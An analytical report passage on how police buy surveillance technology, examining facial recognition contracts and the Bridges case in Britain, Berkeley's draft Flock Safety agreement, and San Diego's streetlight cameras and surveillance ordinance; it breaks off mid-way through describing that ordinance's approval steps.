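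Stage 1 of British Transport Police's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2026) lists Bedroq as the supplier of both the cameras and NeoFace, NEC's facial recognition software. Because Bedroq resells NEC hardware, the two companies "joined together and provided one quote". If the order did come from BLC0168, two of its three vendors made a single offer, which left at most Digital Barriers to compete with them. So little competition would make it harder for a force to negotiate better privacy terms.

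The DPIA also sets out how long the force keeps data:

- When a passer-by triggers no alert, the software immediately deletes the biometric template, the set of numbers that represents the face.
- The force deletes the watchlist, and the data from any alert, within 24 hours of the deployment.
- It deletes the camera footage within 31 days.

There are exceptions for investigations, complaints and approved testing. These limits are specific enough for an auditor to check, but they bind Bedroq only if the contract repeats them.

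The published version of the assessment is dated February 10, 2026, sixteen weeks after the contract award, although according to the form's first page, staff should start "during the early planning stages". Staff may have written earlier drafts. The pilot began in February, so the force could still have completed the assessment before it scanned anyone, as the law requires. But by then it was three months into an eleven-month contract, and any protection missing from the contract would have been difficult to add. The approver's name, role and date are blank in the published copy of stage 2.

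On the stage 1 form, the force did not tick the boxes for using "a third-party data processor" or for outsiders' access to its systems. It may have been right, because a vendor that only sells equipment and never handles the data is not a processor. Hertfordshire's police, who also use NEC software, write that NEC has no access to police data because the computer in the van has no connection to the outside world. But an engineer who repairs the laptop, or a support service that receives error reports containing faces, might well handle personal data. The contract can prevent this by barring remote access, requiring an officer to supervise repairs and keeping the storage drives with the force.

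### Who is responsible for privacy

In December 2025 a member of Parliament asked whether the Home Office had given forces guidance on issuing contracts for live facial recognition. The minister replied on January 5 that it had not (Jones, 2026, *Police*). She wrote that contracting decisions were for individual forces and that BlueLight Commercial's framework was available to support them. The framework's call and award notice contain no privacy terms. The minister also expected forces to follow the Surveillance Camera Code of Practice. The College of Policing's *Live facial recognition* does give national guidance on using the technology, covering overt deployments to find people on a watchlist.

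| Level | What it decides | Its responsibility for privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Home Office | National law, codes and some funding | Setting the rules; as of January 2026, no guidance on these contracts |
| BlueLight Commercial | Which vendors to admit, and on what core terms | The terms that every ordering force inherits |
| Police force | Whether to order, who goes on watchlists, the software's settings, retention | Controller of the data; must complete the DPIA and check for discrimination |
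| Vendor | Design, training data and updates | Whatever the contract requires, plus a processor's duties if it handles the data |

The police force therefore bears most of the legal responsibility, though it may know less about the software than any other party in the table except perhaps the Home Office.

A force can also use the technology without buying it. Hertfordshire planned a one-day trial in Watford for July 25, 2026, the day of a high-risk soccer match, using a van borrowed from neighboring Bedfordshire. The responsible officer signed Hertfordshire Constabulary's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2026) on July 23 and submitted it to the data protection staff the same day. According to the form, an adviser will try to give an initial response within ten working days. The force answered no to the question "High risk DPIA?", whereas British Transport Police treat live facial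 recognition as an example of high-risk processing. Parts of the text seem to come from Metropolitan Police Service (MPS) documents, since one sentence explains how the technology improves "the MPS's chances" of finding someone.

Bedfordshire's own paperwork was better. According to Bedfordshire Police's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2025), the force first submitted an assessment in March 2024 and reviewed it in June 2025, a month before it bought its vans. But its assessment cannot replace Hertfordshire's, because each force chooses its own watchlist and location. A loan between forces also produces no contract notice, so anyone tracking the technology through purchasing records would miss its use in Watford.

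### The Bridges judgment

The leading case on what a police force must check is the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020). It concerned an earlier deployment of NEC's NeoFace Watch software. Edward Bridges challenged South Wales Police for scanning faces on a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and at an arena in March 2018. He won on three of his five grounds.

The first reason he won was that the force's rules left too much to individual officers. The rules did not properly limit who could go on a watchlist or where the cameras could go, so the scanning failed the requirement in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights that any interference with private life be "in accordance with the law". The force's procedure did cap watchlists at 2,000 images, "due to contract restrictions", so a term in the vendor's contract had become one of the few firm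 limits on the system. The cap did not help the force in court because it did not restrict who could be put on a watchlist.

The second successful ground concerned the DPIA. Bridges's lawyers and the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, argued that it neglected people who were not on a watchlist. The judges found some of this criticism unfair, because the DPIA recognized that Article 8 was relevant and stated that the force meant to process as many faces as possible. It failed because it assumed that the scanning would comply with Article 8, when the rules on watchlists and locations were too loose to ensure this. The force had therefore not assessed the risks created by so much discretion or planned measures against them, both of which section 64 of the Data Protection Act 2018 requires. If a buyer does not yet have a policy on who can be put on a watchlist and where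 the system can be used, even a careful DPIA will probably be defective.

For purchasing, the most important ground was the public sector equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, which requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. Bridges claimed that South Wales Police had never properly found out whether NeoFace Watch was biased, though he did not claim that it was.

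The force relied partly on a review by one of its constables, Dominic Edgell, of 290 alerts, 208 of which were false. The false alerts made up 66% of alerts for men and 82% of alerts for women, though many of the women's false alerts were matches to just two people with very generic features. Edgell classed the people involved in 98.5% of the false alerts as "white north European" and concluded that he had seen no bias.

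The judges pointed out that he did not know who had walked past the cameras. Without the crowd's racial makeup, the false alerts were consistent with bias in either direction. All but three of the 208 false alerts involved white people. If the crowd was 99.5% white, everyone else made up 0.5% of it but triggered about 1.4% of the false alerts, so each of them was about three times as likely as a white person to trigger one. If the crowd was 95% white, they were less than a third as likely. The force could not recover the missing numbers because the system, to protect privacy, deleted the data of people who triggered no alert. This made it impossible to check for bias from live deployments alone, so the force needed a separate test.

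### Why the vendor's secrecy was no excuse

Paul Roberts of NEC, the vendor, gave evidence that the training data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities. He would not release the data's precise makeup, scale or sources, which he called commercially sensitive. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, replied that such general statements were not enough to rule out bias.

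The court did not decide which of them was right about the software. It held that the force had never tried to satisfy itself about bias, "either directly or by way of independent verification". NEC's wish for confidentiality "may be understandable", but the equality duty belongs to the public authority, which cannot delegate it. The authority must take reasonable steps to get any relevant information it lacks.

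The force also argued that an officer checked every alert before anyone acted on it. The judges answered that people also make mistakes in identifying faces, and that a human check does not show whether the software is biased. They did not expect less of the force during a trial and, if anything, thought it more important to gather the information before or during one.

The only remedy in the judgment was a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully. The court did not find NeoFace Watch biased or ban live facial recognition. It also rejected Bridges's argument that the two deployments were disproportionate, because it considered the effect on each passer-by negligible and refused to multiply it by the size of the crowd. The case was about using the software, but it has clear consequences for buying it, because a force has the most power to get information before it signs, while the vendor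 still wants the sale.

### What to demand before signing

The right-hand column below is an inference from the judgment, which contains no contract terms.

| What the court held | What the buyer should require |
|---|---|
| The force must check for bias itself or get independent verification | Before the award, an independent test of the version on offer, at the setting the force will use, with false alerts and missed matches broken down by race and sex |
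| A vendor's commercial secrecy does not excuse the force | Permission to commission further tests and publish the results |
| The duty continues after the first decision | Notice before each software update, a new test where the matching has changed, and a right to refuse the update |
| A trial gets no exemption | The same terms for pilots, loans and free offers |
| The DPIA must assess the real risks and safeguards | A full account of what the system records, who can reach it and how it deletes data, in time for the DPIA to influence the award |
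| Rules must limit who goes on a watchlist and where cameras go | Software that records a reason for each watchlist entry, and a log of each deployment's place and authorizing officer |

A force may be able to meet this duty without seeing the vendor's training data. Jain thought a thorough evaluation of that data was necessary, but the court accepted the possibility of independent verification. Testing the finished product also measures its errors more directly, since a balanced training set can still produce unequal error rates. If a vendor refuses both disclosure and testing, the force cannot meet its duty and should reject the proposal.

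BlueLight Commercial could collect this evidence once, when it admits vendors to the framework, so that forces do not have to collect it separately. Each force would still have to read the evidence and judge it against its own plans.

British Transport Police have better evidence than South Wales Police had. Stage 2 of their *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2026) relies on a March 2023 study in which the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the accuracy and fairness of the vendor's algorithm. The court had this kind of independent check in mind. But Roberts told the court that NEC typically releases a new version every year, so a buyer signing in October 2025 needed either proof that it was getting the version the laboratory had tested or a test of the newer one.

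The choice of alert threshold also matters. The software gives each comparison a similarity score and raises an alert when the score exceeds the threshold. Hertfordshire's DPIA repeats a summary of the laboratory's findings for the Met and South Wales, which says there are settings at which differences between demographic groups are not statistically significant. A lower threshold may therefore bring the differences back. British Transport Police chose 0.64, which they describe as above the recommended level. That is a sensible precaution as long as scores in the version they bought mean the same thing as in the version tested.

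The force also plans regular tests in which staff volunteers are put on a special watchlist and walk past the cameras. These tests show how often the software misses someone it should recognize, but little about how often it mistakes a stranger for a wanted person, the risk that Bridges raised. If a deployment causes concern, the force "may approach the supplier" for more testing. Unless the contract covers such testing, the supplier may refuse or set its own price.

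### What the public can obtain

The UK government has a standard form for disclosing algorithms, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS). Public bodies use it to describe tools that significantly influence decisions about people, stating what each tool does, what data it uses and how staff oversee it. The form also has fields for the supplier, the purchasing procedure and the terms of the supplier's access to data. The call and the award notice for BLC0168 do not give those access terms.

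Since 2024 the government has required central departments to publish these records, and it later extended the requirement to some agencies that deal with the public. The requirement is government policy, not statute, and does not cover police forces. A facial recognition system run by the Home Office would therefore ordinarily need a record, but the same system run by a police force would not. Forces can publish records voluntarily, as Hampshire and Thames Valley police did for a tool that assesses risk in domestic abuse cases.

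The Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to police forces, including British Transport Police. Anyone may ask for documents, and the force normally has 20 working days to answer. It can refuse if finding the material would take more than 18 hours. It can also withhold information if releasing it would harm law enforcement or someone's commercial interests, but only after weighing the public interest in disclosure.

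One requester asked British Transport Police for their facial recognition policy, its legal basis, any data protection impact assessment (DPIA), and the number of true and false alerts at each deployment. The force has since put its DPIA online. The document is marked as disclosable, but its page header forbids distribution outside the force without permission.

A request about the purchase itself could list the BLC0168 specification, the framework's standard order terms, the force's completed order and the test report for the version delivered. A force would struggle to argue that releasing the specification would harm anyone's commercial interests, because BlueLight Commercial offered it free worldwide in 2024. The force could more easily justify keeping prices and technical details in the winning bids confidential.

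### The 2026 ruling and the planned law

In April 2026, two High Court judges upheld the Met's policy on live facial recognition in *Thompson and Carlo v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis*. Shaun Thompson, a community worker, was passing London Bridge in February 2024 when the software matched him to a picture of his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, argued that the policy still let officers use the cameras almost anywhere.

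The judges disagreed. The policy, which the Met adopted seven months after the Thompson stop, permits three uses: at crime or missing-person hotspots, in protective security operations, and where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be present. It also sets criteria for watchlists and requires authorization and a proportionality assessment for every deployment. The court found these rules materially different from the ones in Bridges. A force preparing to buy live facial recognition could model its own policy on the Met's.

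The claimants did not bring a challenge under the equality duty, so the ruling does not change the Court of Appeal's decision about vendors and bias testing. On the day of the judgment, Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that an appeal was planned.

Legislation may soon replace much of this case law. The Home Office ran a consultation from December 2025 to February 12, 2026, and published its response on November 4. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) commits the government to a statutory framework that would cover the police and other public bodies and give users of the technology specific powers and duties. A new independent body would take over and expand the work of the existing overseers.

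The accompanying announcement, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), is more specific about testing. Any such technology used by police would need rigorous, independent tests for bias by age, gender or race. The new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that broke the rules, and ministers would write a statutory code of practice. The government has meanwhile spent £11 million to triple the number of facial recognition vans, and says their algorithm has already been independently tested.

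A testing rule would make the main purchasing lesson of Bridges an explicit obligation and would cover age as well as race and sex. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked who will judge whether a particular technology works and is acceptable, and whether the new body will have enough resources. When he wrote on November 17, the government had not yet introduced to Parliament the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the new rules.

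BLC0168 runs until about April 2029, so contracts that police forces sign now may well still be running when the law changes. A prudent buyer would require the vendor to meet any new statutory testing standard at its own expense, and would keep the right to end the contract without penalty if a court or regulator stops the force from using the software.

The government wants a new National Police Service to buy technology centrally, a proposal that the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026) will examine. A national buyer would have far more bargaining power with NEC than a force spending £140,000, and could afford to test every new version. But a bad clause in its contracts could affect every force in the country.

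## Berkeley's contract with Flock Safety, clause by clause

Anyone can read the contract that Flock Safety offered to Berkeley, California, whereas the core terms of Britain's facial recognition framework are hard to obtain. Berkeley police already used 52 Flock license-plate readers when they asked the city council in March 2026 to add the company's drones, video cameras and investigative software, and to put everything under one master services agreement. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026), a civilian body that reviews police policy, published the draft agreement in the papers for its March 11 meeting.

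A week later, the Berkeley Police Accountability Board asked the council for nine amendments. Its letter, in *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026), is advocacy, and the draft supports most but not all of its criticisms. The city never signed the draft.

The city had not called for proposals. In *Public Safety Technology*, the city manager and the police chief, Buddenhagen and Louis (2026), told the council that buying through Omnia, a purchasing cooperative, satisfied the city's competition rules. They also wrote that no other vendor could supply every product on one platform, and that Flock would take 10% off the new products, saving over $100,000, if the city signed by the end of March. The deadline left little time for scrutiny, and board members received the draft less than 27 hours before they met.

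### What each clause allowed

| Section | What it allows | Amendment the board proposed |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1, 4.2: data ownership | Berkeley owns its data; Flock has an irrevocable license to use it to provide the service | Limit the 4.1 license to the service and end it with the contract |
| 4.3: anonymized data | Flock may strip out identifying details and use the result forever, including for its other products | End the license with the contract and bar general product development |
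| 2.4: upgrades | Flock may change the platform when it thinks this necessary or useful, including for its competitive position | Require the city's written consent to changes in access, sharing or search |
| 9.1: liability | Flock owes at most twelve months' fees, except for gross negligence, willful misconduct or indemnities | Raise or supplement the cap for breaches and unauthorized access |
| 11.3: assignment | Either side may transfer the contract to an affiliate or to a buyer of its business without consent | Require the city's written consent |
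| 7.2: termination | Either side may leave over a material breach that the other fails to cure in 30 days | Let the city leave on reasonable notice without proving a breach |
| 11.15: "morality" | Flock may leave if a scandal or indictment involving the city would harm Flock's reputation | Give the city a similar right if Flock is indicted, breaks the law or shares data without authority |

The board's first amendment partly repeats the draft, since section 4.1 already lets Flock use the data only as necessary to serve Berkeley. The end date for that license would have been new. Section 7.3 keeps all of section 4 in force after the contract ends, so the license would continue after the service ended. Section 5.1 requires each side to return or destroy the other's confidential information at the end of the contract, including non-public data from the cameras, but Flock would not have to certify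 that it had done so. The board's eighth amendment would require a certificate and extend the duty to anonymized data.

On section 4.3 the board objects that plate scans with times and places are easy to trace back to a person. The draft's definition is strict, however. It covers only data altered so irreversibly that nobody can identify a person "directly or indirectly". If the board is right about plate scans, they would fail the definition and Flock could not use them under this license. But Flock would be the one applying the definition, and the draft gives the city no way to check the result. (Testing whether data are really anonymous is a subject of its own.)

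The board says Flock used section 2.4 to silently turn on data sharing in other cities, which is an inference about those cities' contracts. In Berkeley's draft, the section ends with an understanding that upgrades will not "materially change any terms or conditions", and section 5.3 bars Flock from sharing footage with third parties without the city's written consent unless the law requires it. Berkeley could therefore have argued that an upgrade that gave outsiders access to its cameras broke the contract, but only after noticing the upgrade. The board's version is better because it requires Flock to ask beforehand.

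The letter is least reliable on liability. The board writes that the cap applies "regardless of the nature or scale of the violation" and does not mention the exception for gross negligence and willful misconduct. It also estimates a year's fees at roughly $65,000 to $80,000 per program. At the staff report's maximum prices, the fixed cameras and the investigative software would each cost between $75,000 and $78,000 a year, but the plate readers would cost $165,000 and the drones $250,000. If the cap covered all four together, it could reach about $567,000. The board's underlying complaint is still sound, because a sharing setting left on by mistake may well be ordinary negligence, to which the cap applies. The draft also excludes indirect damages, and residents' loss of privacy would be hard to turn into a claim for money even without a cap.

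Section 11.3 lets either party transfer the contract to whoever buys its business. In practice only Flock could use this clause, since cities aren't sold, and Berkeley would have no say over who took over the system holding its plate records and video.

Under section 11.17, Berkeley may leave the contract on 30 days' notice, without penalty, if the council does not appropriate the money. The board overlooks this section when it describes the city as bound for the full term unless it can prove a material breach or Flock becomes insolvent. The contract also would not renew automatically. A council that had lost faith in Flock could have refused to fund the next year, but it had no clear right to leave in the middle of a budget year, when it might discover that outsiders had been searching the city's data.

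Section 11.15 lets Flock leave the agreement on terms that are odd in a police contract. A scandal in the police department could let Flock switch off the cameras, even if the scandal had nothing to do with them.

### Why default settings matter

A single software setting can matter more than many contract clauses, because sharing can be turned on even when the contract prohibits it. Flock's customers can let other agencies search their plate records, and Flock's "lookup" tools open those records to agencies across a state or the country.

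Mountain View, the California city that cancelled its Flock contract in February 2026, is the clearest example. According to the Berkeley Police Accountability Board, Mountain View police discovered that Flock had "silently enabled" a nationwide setting. Federal agencies, including the Air Force and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, accessed the city's license plate data through it, in violation of state law and department policy. Statewide lookup had been on for 29 of the city's 30 cameras since they were installed. More than 250 California agencies ran about 600,000 searches that the city had not authorized, over more than a year. The police chief shut down all the cameras on February 2, three weeks before the council voted to cancel the contract.

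This is the board's summary of what the city found. The Mayors Innovation Project's account agrees about the federal access, but the figures for statewide searches come from the board. The total of 600,000 measures how often outsiders could look at local records without the city's agreement, but many of those were probably searches of the whole state network, including Mountain View's cameras, so it does not measure interest in Mountain View's drivers.

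In Flock's defense, Buddenhagen and Louis wrote that Berkeley staff had contacted agencies with publicized problems and confirmed that every problem came from default settings that were "permissive out of the box", not from Flock overriding anyone's choices. This clears the company of one kind of bad faith, but drivers lose the same privacy whether a vendor turns sharing on later or ships the product with it on. A permissive default also makes consent harder to judge, because a customer that never opened the settings page can look like one that chose to share.

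In July 2025 a police audit found that outside agencies had used statewide lookup to search Berkeley's plate data with the terms "ICE" and "CBP", the initials of the two main federal immigration enforcement agencies. The board also reports that in August 2025 an audit by the Illinois Secretary of State found that Flock had broken state law by letting US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) access Illinois plate data through the national lookup.

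### Flock's replies

Flock confirmed part of how this happened. In *Ensuring Local Compliance*, a statement of August 25, 2025, its chief executive, Langley (2025), wrote that some of the company's public statements had "inadvertently provided inaccurate information" about its federal work. He said that Flock had no contract with any agency of the Department of Homeland Security, but had run limited pilots with CBP and Homeland Security Investigations to combat human trafficking and fentanyl distribution. It had paused all federal pilots the week before. He also conceded that Flock had failed to design separate permissions for federal users that would let local agencies comply with their own laws.

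Langley promised several changes:

- Flock would put all federal customers in a distinct "Federal" category, visible in sharing requests and audits.
- It would no longer add federal users to statewide or nationwide lookup.
- It would offer customers more training on sharing settings and user roles.
- Its chief legal officer would lead work to let each agency decide whether and when to share, in line with local law and community norms.

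At Berkeley's council meeting in May 2026, Flock's representative, Trevor Chandler, said the company "could have and should have done many things better" but had fixed the problems in 2025, mostly in August, and had had no new breaches (The Berkeley Scanner, *Berkeley extends Flock camera contract; drones postponed*, 2026). He said that California agencies could no longer share data outside the state, and that Flock had removed all sharing with federal agencies and added filters against searches about immigration and reproductive health. He also said Flock was the only major plate-reader company without an ICE contract.

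Mountain View's discovery came months after these fixes, but much of the access may have been older, so the discovery does not contradict Chandler. The filters are harder to judge, because if they work on the reason an officer types in, an officer could get past them by typing "investigation" instead of "immigration". The draft contract contained none of these product changes. They were promises about how the software worked at the time, and section 2.4 would have allowed Flock to alter it again. The board's consent amendment would have helped keep the changes in place.

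### The $75,000 penalty

In an amendment attached to the staff report, Flock also offered Berkeley a penalty of $75,000 for each time the company caused unauthorized sharing of the city's data. Buddenhagen and Louis presented this as Flock accepting consequences for violations, but the penalty has exceptions that cover much of what had gone wrong elsewhere.

Flock would owe nothing if the customer had "initiated, authorized, or facilitated" the access, which includes taking part in a lookup tool through the software's settings. In a case like Mountain View's, the outcome would depend on who had turned the tool on. The city would have a good claim if Flock had done it without telling the city, but if the tool was on by default and an employee clicked through the setup screens, Flock could reply that the city had facilitated the sharing. Flock would also owe nothing for access by federal agents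 working under a local agency's supervision or logins, for disclosures in emergencies, or for disclosures after someone got around its controls.

A violation means one act or incident, however many records it involves. One setting left on for a year might therefore cost Flock $75,000 in total, or 12.5 cents per search across 600,000 searches.

The amendment also makes the payment the city's "sole and exclusive remedy" for unauthorized sharing. It preserves Berkeley's rights under the data clauses but does not mention section 7.2, so Flock could argue that Berkeley had to accept the payment and stay in the contract. The main agreement prevails where it conflicts with the amendment, so the liability cap might apply to the penalties. The word "penalty" is also a risk, because US courts generally refuse to enforce sums meant to punish a breach rather than estimate the loss. The board's ninth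 amendment would set minimum penalties outside the cap and extend them to features that Flock activates without authority.

Staff had copied the idea from a clause in Oakland's $2.25 million Flock contract, which the city council approved 7 to 1 in December 2025. But Oakland still had not signed the contract in August 2026, according to the Oakland Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026), so the clause was not yet in force there.

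### How Flock's standard terms changed

Berkeley negotiated its draft contract, and staff reported that Flock had accepted every change the city attorney proposed. Many customers instead sign an order form that refers to terms on Flock's website. Those terms changed repeatedly in 2025 and 2026.

Earlier Flock contracts also included a lasting license. In one in the files of the City of Santa Ana, the company promised not to sell data the customer uploaded, but received a perpetual right to use and distribute anonymized data and could train machine-learning systems on it. Another early version, in Law Insider's *Common use of Agency Data Clause in Contracts*, limits the perpetual license to aggregated data. Berkeley's draft improves on Santa Ana's text by giving Flock no right to distribute anonymized data. Its definition of anonymized data is nearly word for word the one in Flock Safety's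 *End-User License Agreement (Insight Omnia Co-Op)* (2025), the company's terms for the Omnia cooperative, so the definition was probably not much negotiated.

The larger change came on February 16, 2026. *The Deal has been Altered Further* (van Pelt, 2026) counts 147 changes from the December 2025 terms. The perpetual license now let Flock "use Customer Data to support and improve Flock's products and services", without having to anonymize the data first. Under the December terms, Flock could use only images stripped of identifying information for machine learning, and it promised to keep them separate and never sell them. The new license covered plate numbers, times and places, and product development is a broad purpose. But the license was tied to Flock's own products, so van Pelt, a critic of the company and not a lawyer, overstates it in concluding that Flock may use the data "for anything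 it wants".

Jay Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, points out that the February terms also gave Flock the exclusive right to decide how, when and in what format customers could access their own data. He advises cities to consult a lawyer before signing or renewing.

Flock answered the day after the change. In the passages that van Pelt quotes, the company called the perpetual license standard in the software industry and argued that its right to improve its services had to continue after any one customer's contract ended. It called the choice of Georgia law standard commercial practice, said that it neither owned nor sold customers' data, and presented the terms as a starting point for negotiation. The license argument has some merit. It is difficult to remove the influence of a city's images from a model trained on them, so a vendor needs some assurance that it may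 keep the model. But it does not need a right to keep using the images themselves, let alone the plates, times and places.

In August 2026 Flock revised the terms again, this time mostly in customers' favor. *Building on Trust* (Haley, 2026), an account by Flock's chief legal officer, attributes the revision to negotiations with customers, critics' demands and officials' concerns. The table compares the three versions with Berkeley's draft.

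| Subject | December 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 | Berkeley's draft, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of data | Banned, but "Customer Data" excluded footage | Ban removed | Ban restored | Banned unless the contract or the city allows it |
| Product development | Images without identifying details | Any customer data, forever | No change announced | Anonymized data, forever |
| Liability for gross negligence | No cap | Capped at a year's fees | No change announced | No cap |
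| Disputes | Law and courts of the customer's state | Arbitration under Georgia law | No change announced | California law and courts |
| Exit if the council withholds funds | Yes, without penalty | Not for "discretionary budget decisions" | Restriction removed | Yes, without penalty |

Haley lists other changes too. Flock added security commitments and clarified its duty to delete data after a contract ends. It gave up a right to disclose data at a government agency's request to prevent imminent harm, and the customer now makes that decision. If Flock shares data without permission from the contract or the customer, this now counts on its face as a breach and entitles the customer to every available remedy. In return, customers must confirm that they have the permissions, signs and consents needed to use the system, and Flock may suspend customers it reasonably suspects of misuse.

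The new standard terms are better than Berkeley's negotiated terms on two points. Berkeley's penalty amendment still excused emergency disclosures and made a fixed payment the only remedy. Haley writes that the revision does not alter negotiated contracts, so a city that signed such a deal in March would have to ask for the improvements. A city whose contract used whatever terms were on the website would get them automatically, but it would also have got the February terms. The safest arrangement is probably to attach a dated copy of the terms to the contract, require both parties to sign any change, and let the buyer adopt later versions if it chooses.

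### The council's votes

The council was due to decide on March 24. The Berkeley Scanner reports that the full package seemed to have the five votes it needed. So many residents wanted to speak that the meeting ran until 1:30 a.m., according to KTVU's *Berkeley delays vote on $2M Flock surveillance expansion*, and the council postponed the decision to June 2. The Berkeley Scanner's *TBS Today, March 25* (2026) reports that a minority of members blocked the vote.

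The decision came sooner, on May 7, after another 156 speakers. The official record, Berkeley City Council's *Annotated Agenda* (2026), shows that the council voted 8 to 1 not to sign the agreement as proposed. By the same vote it asked staff to draft a rule for terminating surveillance vendors that commit violations, and contract language obliging a vendor to tell the city about any request for its data. It then voted 5 to 4 to extend the plate-reader contract for twelve months, at up to $200,000, and to order a call for proposals for the whole package. (The Berkeley Scanner counts the call among the nearly unanimous items, but the record puts it in the 5-to-4 vote.)

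The council also gave its negotiators a list of terms to seek for the extension. In March, councilmember Blackaby's *Public Safety Technology* (2026) had proposed doubling the penalty to $150,000, letting the city leave at any time, and paying annually so that the city would owe nothing for later years if it left. The council also asked the negotiators to explore a $290,000 penalty, which is more than the extension is worth. If the old contract caps liability at a year's fees, as the draft did, the parties would have to exempt the penalty from the cap for the city to collect it in full.

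Turning down the new agreement also kept the plate readers under a contract dated December 7, 2023. Section 11.14 of the rejected draft would have replaced that contract's data clauses with newer ones. The extension therefore protects drivers better only if the negotiators carried the newer clauses over.

Three days before the vote, the Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026) asked in a memo for a call for proposals with detailed technical specifications. The city published one on July 2, with proposals due on August 20. The City of Berkeley (2026) may award its six parts separately or together, and The Berkeley Scanner's *Berkeley police hope to seek bids soon for drones, cameras* (2026) gives an estimated cost of up to $2.4 million. Separate awards would address the board's concern about depending on one company, though staff had argued that one platform means one set of access logs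 and easier audits. The introduction to the call, City of Berkeley's *Public Safety Technology* (2026), lists civilian oversight, auditability and data protection among the program's aims. How much protection that gives depends on the detailed requirements and on how evaluators score them.

### Which failures a buyer can prevent

Berkeley could have caught the permissive defaults with a good call for proposals. Evaluators can ask each vendor for a new account with its factory settings, then check which agencies can search it. They can also ask how the system treats federal users, for whom Flock had no separate permissions before August 2025. A buyer can see the perpetual license and the missing right to leave by reading the contract, so it can publish its own terms with the call and let vendors price them. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board also cites security researchers who found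 67 Flock cameras streaming to the open internet without passwords in January 2026. An independent security test before the award might have found such a weakness, though it could miss cameras set up badly afterwards.

Other failures appear only once the system is in use. Berkeley's police found the "ICE" and "CBP" searches by auditing their logs, whereas Mountain View's problem lasted more than a year because, in the board's view, nobody was reading that city's logs. The board wants audits at least monthly. Counting searches by agency would have revealed the outside searches in the first month, even with tens of thousands of searches a month, too many to read individually. The vendor should also log every change of setting, with the time and the person responsible. Without that record, a city could not prove who had turned on a lookup tool, and the penalty clause would be of little use.

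A contract with the vendor cannot prevent every failure. An officer at an approved agency can run a search for a federal agent and enter a plausible reason. A police department can choose to share data illegally. According to the board, California's attorney general alleged this in an October 2025 lawsuit against the city of El Cajon. A court can also order disclosure. Staff assured the council that immigration authorities could not get footage with an administrative subpoena alone, but section 5.3 does not mention immigration. It lets Flock disclose footage when the law requires it, and Flock must notify the city and seek its consent only "to the extent legally permitted".

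Technical limits protect privacy better here than promises do. For the city's proposed drones, a UC Berkeley law center recommended in the Berkeley Police Accountability Board's meeting papers that only the city hold the encryption keys, which would leave the vendor with little readable footage to hand over. The board also reports that Flock reactivated a camera in Eugene, Oregon, after the police had ordered it shut down, and that the police learned of this from a resident. Section 10.1 of Berkeley's draft contract barred the city from removing or tampering with Flock's hardware, so an officer who disconnected such a camera might have put the city in breach. A buyer should reserve the right to cover or unplug any camera itself. It can also shorten the 30 days for which Flock normally keeps footage, which would leave fewer records to search.

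## San Diego and the city laws that require public approval of surveillance purchases

San Diego's council bought thousands of streetlight cameras in December 2016 as part of an energy project, and they drew little notice until police began using them. After a public backlash, the city passed an ordinance requiring published reports and a council vote before it acquires surveillance technology. The council approved license plate readers under the new process in 2023 and ended their use in November 2026.

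### Cameras bought as streetlights

In the City of San Diego's *Request for Council Action* (2016), the Environmental Services Department sought approval for a $30.3 million lease from General Electric (GE) to replace about 14,000 outdoor lights. The executive summary lists energy savings of $2.4 million a year, longer-lasting lamps and better light, but does not mention cameras. The attached ordinance includes "public safety" among the possible uses of the light poles.

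In January 2020 the San Diego City Attorney's Office's *Report on Intelligent Cities Street Lights* (2020) addressed what the council had been told. The contract's price schedule offered access to "photos and video collected from intelligent lighting sensors", so a councilmember who read that far could have known. (The office had itself approved the 2016 ordinance, so it had an interest in showing that the council was informed.)

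Under the contract, the city owned the "source data", meaning the raw recordings and the anonymous codes that the streetlights made from them, such as a record that a vehicle of a certain size had passed at a certain speed. GE's subsidiary Current owned the "processed data" it derived from those codes, such as analyses of traffic patterns. The City Attorney's Office said the processed data contained no personal information, and Current reported that it had not sold any.

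These were fairly good terms on ownership, but they did not cover what the city would do with its own video. Each streetlight stored about five days of video. The city could have set the storage time to zero without paying Current anything, as Portland, Oregon, had done with the same equipment.

Police took well over a year to realize that the streetlights contained cameras, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article reposted by PANA, an immigrant-support group opposed to the cameras. They first requested footage in August 2018, for a homicide case, and had no written procedure for the system until March 2019. By January 2020 they had sought footage in more than 200 investigations. Most concerned serious crimes or collisions, but eleven concerned vandalism and one concerned illegal dumping. The 2019 procedure barred police from adding license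 plate readers to the streetlights, but it was only a department rule, and the department proposed adding them four years later.

In September 2020 the mayor ordered the 3,000 cameras and sensors switched off until the city had an ordinance, according to Cities Today. The city still had to repay the 13-year lease.

### How the ordinance works

The San Diego City Council adopted the Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Ordinance in August 2022. The council's *Ordinance Number O-21762* (2024) amended that law and contains the current process.

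1. City staff write an impact report and a use policy. The impact report covers how the technology works, its cost, its risks, the alternatives, other governments' experience and whether a vendor will handle the data. The use policy sets the permitted uses, who has access, how long the city keeps data, who else may receive it and how the city will check compliance.
2. Staff hold a public meeting in every council district where they plan to use the technology.
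3. Before asking vendors for proposals, staff send both documents to the Privacy Advisory Board. It can support the plan, propose changes to the policy, object or take no position. Staff may proceed to the council if the board has not acted within 90 days.
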